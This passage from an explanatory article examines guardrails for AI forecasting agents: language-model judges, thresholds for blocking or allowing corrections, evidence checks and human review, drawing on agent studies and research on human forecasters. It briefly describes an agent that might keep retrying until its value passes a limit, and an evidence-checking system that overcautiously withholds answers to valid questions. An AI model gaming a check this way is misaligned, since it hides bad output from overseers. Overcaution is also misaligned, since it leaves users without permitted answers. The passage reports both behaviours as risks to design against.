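A judge that scores 0.88 could be wrong about most of the forecasts it flags in everyday use, where most forecasts are reasonable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts are bad, and the judge still misses 12% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 12% of the good ones. It would catch 44 bad forecasts but also flag 114 good ones, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. If each flag triggered an override, the software would replace more good forecasts than bad ones.

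In the second test, the models also received the dates of promotions. A forecast was reasonable if it had a spike for the coming promotion when past promotions had raised sales, or no spike when they had not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best, with an F1 score of 0.84. The hardest case for every model was when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast had no spike for the next one. This is a serious weakness because an agent should correct such an error, and if the agent misses it, the judge may well miss it too.

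The third test used real sales data from M5, a public forecasting competition. The researchers picked 1,000 product-level series at random and showed the models 120 days of sales from each, followed by a 28-day forecast from Chronos. At first, the models called most forecasts unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. Even then, the share flagged ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40% for Claude 4 Opus. A developer who switched models without changing the prompt could get about 20 times as many alerts.

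Flagged forecasts had a higher median error than unflagged ones for every model, by 17% for Claude 4 Opus and 74% for Llama 4 Maverick. However, every model accepted some forecasts with very large errors, and one model wrongly flagged a reasonable forecast because of an unusual spike in the past data.

It is also unclear what the models detected. Even the best possible forecasts for products with erratic sales tend to have large errors, so a judge that flagged every erratic product would probably look successful on this test. Comparing the models with a simple measure of volatility would help settle this, but on the real data Bhan and colleagues compared them only with each other.

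All the models in these tests date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, though Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus did worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests with 2026 models.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, instead use a language model as a judge that can only choose among the many possible futures a forecasting model generates. One prompt ranks short continuations as the forecast is built up, and another scores each complete forecast from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the language model gives each one. For example, a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of a 4 give a score of 5.8.

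The software chooses a single forecast by first taking the five with the highest combined value, which also counts the scores of related candidates. It then picks the one of these five closest to the center of all the candidates. This reduces the influence of a mistakenly high score for an extreme forecast. If the text is irrelevant to part of the forecast period, the model does not rank the continuations for that part.

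The method consistently improved on the forecasting model alone in tests with two forecasting models and four language models. Because the language model never writes a number, it cannot make an arithmetic error in the forecast, but it also cannot add anything the forecasting model did not generate. For example, if a promotion should cause a spike and none of the candidates has one, the language model has no good option.

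A judge can also review the agent's work before it gives a final answer. *TS-Agent* (Liu, Fons and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about time series by running analytical tools. After each step, a critic checks whether the tool was suitable, whether the result is plausible and whether more evidence is needed. The agent and the critic are both GPT-4o-mini, with different prompts. A final check rejects any answer that lacks the required evidence. For a question about where an anomaly occurs, for example, the agent's log must show that there is an anomaly and which part of the series contains it.

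The researchers removed each component in turn. Without the critic, accuracy fell slightly on simple questions and more on questions that required multi-step reasoning. The agent also took more steps, apparently because it spent longer on unproductive approaches. Removing the final check also lowered accuracy, mostly on the harder questions, but the agent took fewer steps because it often stopped before it had enough evidence.

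This is encouraging evidence for reviewing an agent's steps, though the questions had definite answers and the agent was not revising forecasts. A forecasting system could copy the final check by requiring specific evidence for each type of correction. For example, the software could accept a holiday adjustment only if the log contains sales for the same holiday in an earlier year. That would stop an agent from guessing, but it would not have prevented the unnecessary adjustments in JudgeCast, because similar past cases supported them.

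## Blocking errors and allowing unusual corrections

A tight limit stops more bad corrections than a loose one, but it also stops more good ones. The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often a flagged correction turns out to be right.

### When blocking is cheaper

Suppose the software flags a correction that is right with probability p. Blocking a right correction costs B, and allowing a wrong one costs E. Over many flagged corrections, blocking costs p × B on average and allowing costs (1 − p) × E. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

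p < E / (E + B)

If blocking a right correction and allowing a wrong one do equal harm, the software should block only when fewer than half of the flagged corrections are right. The harm is equal when it is measured by absolute error and the actual value matches either the baseline or the revised forecast. For example, if the agent cuts a forecast from 1,000 to 400, either mistake leaves an error of 600. In the earlier jobless-claims example, E is about 1.95 million claims and B about 2.89 million, so returning to the baseline is better than allowing the agent's value only if p is below about 40%.

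The two mistakes often cost very different amounts of money. Suppose a shop stocks exactly what it forecasts, and loses $8 for each unit it runs short and $2 for each unit left over. The baseline is 1,000 units.

| Agent's revised forecast | Cost of blocking if right (B) | Cost of allowing if wrong (E) | Block if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 20% |
| 500 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 80% |

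This shop should be lenient with large increases and strict with large cuts, so the same percentage limit for both would work poorly.

The probability p is the share of corrections the software flags that are right, and it can be low even for a good agent. The next table uses invented counts for 10,000 corrections.

| Situation | Gross errors beyond the limit | Right corrections beyond the limit | p |
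|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, weaker agent | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Ordinary weeks, better agent | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Holiday weeks, weaker agent | 50 | 200 | 80% |
| Holiday weeks, better agent | 5 | 200 | 98% |

In the first row, only 0.5% of the agent's corrections are gross errors, yet five in six flagged corrections are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, blocking makes sense only in that row. A limit that helps with one language model can therefore do harm when developers switch to a better one. Real jumps in the data raise p only if the agent predicts them, because an agent that misses a jump proposes nothing unusual.

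*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar choice by comparing a standard formula for ordering stock with a system in which Gemini 3 Flash could override the formula. The score is profit as a share of an optimistic upper limit. When demand varied randomly around a constant average, allowing overrides lowered the score from 0.802 to 0.771, partly because the model sometimes treated noise as a shift in demand. When demand was rising steadily, overrides raised the score from 0.626 to 0.761.

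Overrides thus worsened results by 0.031 in the first case and improved them by 0.135 in the second. For a mix of these two kinds of product, allowing overrides improves results on average if more than 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.135), or about 19%, of the products have rising demand.

### The Spring Festival revision

The ticket-sales agent's revision for the 2026 Spring Festival shows a possible drawback of a strict limit. Liao and colleagues made the forecast on February 1 for the 23 days to February 23. The official holiday covered the last nine days. The baseline came from TimesFM, a pre-trained forecasting model given only past sales.

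The agent looked up the holiday dates and found that the matching period in 2025 ran from January 28 to February 4. It then made two edits, each with a confidence score of 0.8. For February 9 to 14, it used sales from the days before the 2025 holiday, which averaged 52% below the baseline. For the holiday itself, it used the 2025 holiday sales, which were about 63% below the baseline.

| Forecast | MAE, holiday | Mean percentage error, holiday | MAE, all 23 days |
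|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (the baseline) | 857 | 263% | 530 |
| Prophet, a model given the holiday dates | 507 | 156% | 342 |
| Agent's revision | 102 | 33% | 119 |

The revision removed 88% of the baseline's holiday error. Prophet's result suggests that part of this gain came from knowing when the holiday was, but Prophet underestimated how far sales would fall.

A limit of plus or minus 50% would have flagged both edits. The paper does not give daily figures, so the effect can only be estimated from its averages. The 2025 holiday sales averaged 441 a day. If that was 63% below the baseline, the baseline averaged about 1,190. Assuming the baseline was too high every day, actual sales averaged about 1,190 − 857, or roughly 330. The ideal cut would therefore have been about 72%, larger than the one the agent made.

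If the software had moved the holiday forecast to the limit, the forecast would have averaged about 595 and its error would have been about 260. That is two and a half times the error of the agent's revision, but still almost four-fifths of the revision's reduction in error from the baseline would have been kept. If the software had instead rejected the edit and restored the baseline, the error would have returned to 857. The software would also have rejected the edit for the days before the holiday, which exceeded the limit by only two percentage points.

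In a longer test, the agent revised a 126-day forecast that included four holidays.

| Holiday | Baseline MAE | Revised MAE | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 304 | 28 | Multiplied by 0.60 |
| Spring Festival | 743 | 89 | Previous year's daily sales, rescaled |
| Qingming | 324 | 169 | Last day multiplied by 0.65 |
| Labor Day | 516 | 59 | Previous year's daily sales |

The 50% limit would have allowed the New Year and Qingming edits, but it would have interfered most with the Spring Festival edit, which brought the largest gain. Over all 126 days, though, the agent's MAE of 186 was no better than Prophet's 183.

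These results come from one air route, and the system's developers tested it themselves. They report no repeat runs and say the paper focuses more on design than on large-scale testing. The case shows that a correct revision can exceed a limit that looks reasonable, but not how often this happens.

The size of the cut is also weak evidence of whether it was right. Spring Festival follows the lunar calendar, so it began 18 days later in 2026 than in 2025. If the agent had copied the 2025 dates, it would have made a similar cut more than two weeks too early. Checking the holiday calendar would distinguish the two revisions, which a percentage limit would treat alike.

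### Evidence from human forecasters

Research on human planners provides far more cases. Fildes and colleagues compared over 60,000 forecasts with actual demand at four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

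Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give more detail on these companies: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At the three manufacturers, adjustments lowered the mean percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, which the researchers attribute mainly to optimism. Banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have improved accuracy by over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin consider such a ban unrealistic for most companies, which need to raise forecasts for promotions.

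The retailer's upward adjustments raised its error from 32% to 65%. However, its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. A forecast log should therefore include what each number represents, or a guardrail may treat a sensible safety margin as an error.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, shows how often adjustments were at least in the right direction. Here, a "small" adjustment is one whose percentage size is below the median for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

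| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

A rule that blocks only large changes would have allowed the least reliable group, small upward adjustments. But when the researchers removed the smaller half of the manufacturers' adjustments in data held back for testing, the mean percentage error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward adjustments and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Many small downward adjustments were in the right direction but did not go far enough.

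### An experiment that banned small adjustments

*Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested such a ban on people. In the study, 130 business students forecast a product's monthly demand for 41 months. Each month, they saw a statistical forecast and could adjust it. Nine months had a sales promotion that the statistical forecast ignored, seven had only rumors or managers' hunches, and 25 had neither.

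One group had no restrictions. For a second group, the software rejected adjustments of up to 31 or 51 units, depending on how noisy the series was. A third group received a warning if they tried to adjust a forecast for a month without a promotion, or if they left a promotion month unadjusted. They could click a button to ignore the warning.

The ban reduced useful adjustments as well as unnecessary ones. The table shows the share of forecasts that the students changed, calculated from the paper's decision trees.

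| Type of month | No restrictions | Small adjustments banned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 15% |
| Rumor | 51% | 39% |
| Promotion | 76% | 61% |

Students responded with a larger adjustment after 35% of rejections in ordinary months and 67% in rumor months. In ordinary months, 93% of these larger adjustments failed to improve the forecast. The average adjustment was 31.2% of the statistical forecast under the ban and 23.2% without it.

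The ban raised the mean percentage error from 23.4% to 27.1%, measured against demand before the researchers added random noise. With no adjustments, the error would have been 22.4%. The unrestricted students beat the statistical forecast only in promotion months, when their error was 22.7%, compared with 30.2% for the forecast. The ban removed most of that benefit, raising the error in those months to 28.9%.

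The warnings did less harm but did not help much. Students ignored more than 77% of the warnings not to adjust, and their overall error was the same as the unrestricted group's.

### Repeated large losses

In *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin studied what planners do after a very bad adjustment. They analyzed monthly sales forecasts for 774 drug products, with more than 18,000 adjustments. They defined a "big loss" as an adjustment that made the error more than twice that of the statistical forecast.

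Only 49% of adjustments improved the forecast, and 25.4% were big losses. After a big loss, planners tended to make another large adjustment to the same product, often repeating the mistake. From the paper's counts, 33% of adjustments that followed a big loss were big losses too, compared with 23% of the others. The researchers found no evidence that planners had simply misjudged the timing of an event. They think planners more likely kept relying on poor information.

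A product's recent record therefore helps to estimate p. Software could tighten the limit after a correction that more than doubled the error, then relax it once the agent's corrections start to help again.

### How agents differ from planners

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large human adjustments do well because making them takes courage. A planner who doubles a forecast may have to explain the result to a senior manager, so planners tend to make such changes only with good evidence. A language model faces no such consequences, and it can make a large change by misplacing a decimal point as easily as by revising carefully. An agent's largest corrections may therefore include both its best and its worst, so developers cannot assume they are reliable.

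The experiment by Goodwin and colleagues also restricted small changes, while most guardrails for agents restrict large ones. Its finding that forecasters may work around a limit is the most likely to apply to agents. An agent might retry until a value passes, as in the earlier frost example. Developers should suspect this if many of the agent's revised forecasts fall just inside the limit.

Agents' mistakes may also be more alike than people's. The drug company's forecasts came from 50 managers in 37 countries, so one person's misunderstanding affected only some of the products. A single agent can apply the same wrong assumption to every series on the same day. But an agent does not get tired, and developers can rerun it on old data with a different limit, which they cannot do with a planner.

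Nobody has yet shown whether agents share the human bias towards optimism. Developers can check by scoring upward and downward corrections separately. If the results differ, they can set a separate limit for each direction.

### Comparing the responses to a flagged value

A guardrail can do more than block or allow a correction. Suppose the baseline is 1,000, the agent proposes 400, and the limit allows cuts of up to 50%. The actual value will be 400 if the agent is right and 1,000 if it is wrong. The table compares the average error under each option. The 23% rate for warnings comes from the student experiment, and the other rates are invented.

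| Response | Error if the agent is right | Error if the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the correction | 0 | 600 |
| Block it and restore the baseline | 600 | 0 |
| Move it to the limit (500) | 100 | 500 |
| Shrink it halfway to the baseline (700) | 300 | 300 |
| Warn a planner, who drops 23% of corrections, right or wrong | 138 | 462 |
| Require evidence, which 90% of right and 30% of wrong corrections have | 60 | 180 |
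| Send it to a person, who decides correctly 80% of the time | 120 | 120 |

In each of the first five rows, the two errors add up to 600, so the average error is 300 if the agent is right half the time. These responses only shift error from one case to the other. Requiring evidence and asking a person do better because they help distinguish right corrections from wrong ones.

**Shrinking towards the baseline** is more attractive when large errors are especially harmful. If forecasts are judged by squared error and the actual value matches one of the two forecasts, the best choice is to keep a share p of the correction. With p at 0.6, the forecast in the example becomes 1,000 − 0.6 × 600 = 640. The average squared error is 86,400, compared with 144,000 for allowing the correction and 216,000 for blocking it. However, the mean absolute error is 288, worse than the 240 for allowing the correction.

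Shrinking also works well if the agent tends to adjust in the right direction but too far. Petropoulos and colleagues recalculated the drug forecasts to see what would have happened if software had acted on each adjustment that followed a big loss. A relative error of 1 means the same accuracy as the statistical forecast.

| Response after a big loss | Relative error of the affected forecasts | Relative error of all forecasts |
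|---|---|---|
| None | 1.142 | 1.021 |
| Warn, if planners drop half of the adjustments | 1.077 | 1.006 |
| Block | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Halve the adjustment | 0.965 | 0.981 |

Halving the adjustments worked better than blocking them, so even these unreliable adjustments contained some useful information. But the recalculation assumes that the planners would not have changed their behavior, and they might have doubled their adjustments if they had learned that the software was halving them.

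For the Spring Festival forecast, halving the agent's correction would have lost about half the gain. The earlier company study found a similar problem with downward adjustments. Halving the retailer's downward adjustments raised the mean percentage error from 23.6% to 27.8%, although halving its upward adjustments lowered the error from 47.7% to 38.5%.

A warning does no harm when the correction is right, as long as the forecast still goes ahead. When the correction is wrong, a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Petropoulos and colleagues assumed that planners would follow half of the warnings, but the students followed less than a quarter of warnings not to adjust. At that rate, the relative error in the table would be about 1.11 instead of 1.077.

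**Requiring stated evidence.** In an earlier experiment cited by Goodwin and colleagues, forecasters who had to give a reason for each adjustment made significantly fewer unnecessary adjustments and just as many useful ones. Even requiring forecasters to say whether they wanted to make an adjustment reduced the unnecessary ones. *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in the OTexts forecasting textbook, also recommends that forecasters document and justify their changes.

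This probably works on people because writing a reason takes effort and makes them think again. A language model can produce a convincing reason for almost any number, and people sometimes do the same. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. Bloomberg's news channel used the capture to explain a rise in the price of US Treasury bonds, then half an hour later used it to explain a fall.

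For an agent, the software should therefore check the evidence itself. For a holiday revision, it could confirm the dates in a calendar, retrieve the previous year's sales and recalculate the percentage change. This check would have accepted the Spring Festival edit and rejected one with the wrong dates. However, it also blocks correct revisions for events with no precedent, such as the first closure of an airport.

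Sometimes the software cannot assess a correction because a fact is missing, such as whether a promotion is confirmed. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) tests a system that answers financial questions using a library of formulas, each with a list of required inputs and checks on their values. If an input is missing, the system requests it. If someone enters a loan's interest rate as 6, the system stops because the formula expects a decimal such as 0.06. For less serious ambiguities, it gives the answer with a warning.

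The researchers tested it on 250 valid questions and 80 that they had altered, for example by removing an input, so that a plain numerical answer would be wrong. All three systems in the table used the same language model and could look up the same formulas.

| System | Altered questions wrongly given a number | Valid questions given a number |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| Checks described in the prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% |
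| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 84.0% |

When the checks were only in the prompt, the model identified the right problem in 65.4% of the altered questions but responded correctly in 55.8%. Developers should therefore use software to control what happens after a failed check.

The blocking rule also applies to VerifiQuant, which, compared with no checks, prevents 38.4 false numbers per 100 bad questions and withholds 15.2 answers per 100 valid questions. If a false number and a withheld answer are equally harmful, the system is worthwhile only when more than about 28% of questions are bad. If a false number is ten times as harmful, the break-even point falls to about 4%.

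Asking the user for clarification can recover many of the withheld answers. When a simulated user who knew the intended calculation clarified the questions, accuracy on the valid questions rose from 81.2% to 93.6%. This is a best case, since real users may not know the answer or may reply too late. A forecasting system needs a deadline for replies and a fallback if none arrives in time.

The result also depends heavily on the formula library. In a further test, five people with financial training judged 34 of 80 new questions to be answerable. VerifiQuant answered only seven of those 34, mostly because its library had no suitable formula for the rest. A forecasting agent whose evidence rules cover only holidays and promotions would be similarly overcautious about a strike or a flood.

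**Sending the value to a person.** A person may know something that neither the agent nor the software does. Baek and colleagues tested this with 69 participants, who managed stock for three products in a classroom game. The score is the same measure of profit as before.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| The standard formula | 0.376 |
| A language model that can override the formula | 0.482 |
| The same model, with optional human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
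| A person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person who also sees the language model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |

People who had the final say and could read the model's reasons did best. They could step in when the model got the situation wrong, for instance by not accounting for a lost order. Occasional guidance brought no visible benefit, so it matters how much control people have and when they use it. The participants reviewed every order for one product at a time, which is much more attention than a planner with thousands of forecasts can give.

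### The cost of too many warnings

The retailer in the company study had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If software flagged 2% of them, it would produce about 520 alerts a week, or 130 per forecaster. At five minutes per alert, each forecaster would spend about 11 hours a week checking them. If one alert in ten flagged a real error, 468 of the 520 would be false alarms.

People are then likely to dismiss alerts without reading them, including the ones that matter. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that participants in forecasting meetings adjust more of the forecasts presented early, because they tire and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. Fildes and Goodwin recommend reviewing the most important products first, as does the OTexts chapter.

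Human review can also cost more than it saves. If the shop's agent wants to raise its forecast from 1,000 to 2,000 units, and such increases are right half the time, allowing all of them costs an average of 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000. A reviewer who makes the correct decision 80% of the time would wrongly block a fifth of the good increases, at $8,000 each, and wrongly allow a fifth of the bad ones, at $2,000 each. The average cost would still be 0.5 × 0.2 × $8,000 + 0.5 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $1,000, and the shop would also have to pay for the reviewer's time. A reviewer who is correct 95% of the time would reduce the average cost of errors to $250.

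Even a perfect reviewer can reduce the expected loss by no more than the smaller of p × B and (1 − p) × E, because the software can already choose between blocking and allowing based on which has the lower expected loss. Developers can rank flagged corrections by this amount and send people the highest-ranked ones, up to the number they have time to check properly. The software can block or allow the rest according to the rule.
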